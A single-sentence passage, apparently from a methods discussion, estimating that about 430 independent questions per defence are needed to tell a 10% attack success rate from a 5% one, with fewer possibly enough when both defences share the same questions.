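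Finally, researchers would need about 430 independent questions for each defence to distinguish a 10% attack success rate from a 5% one fairly reliably, though fewer may be enough if both defences are tested on the same questions.
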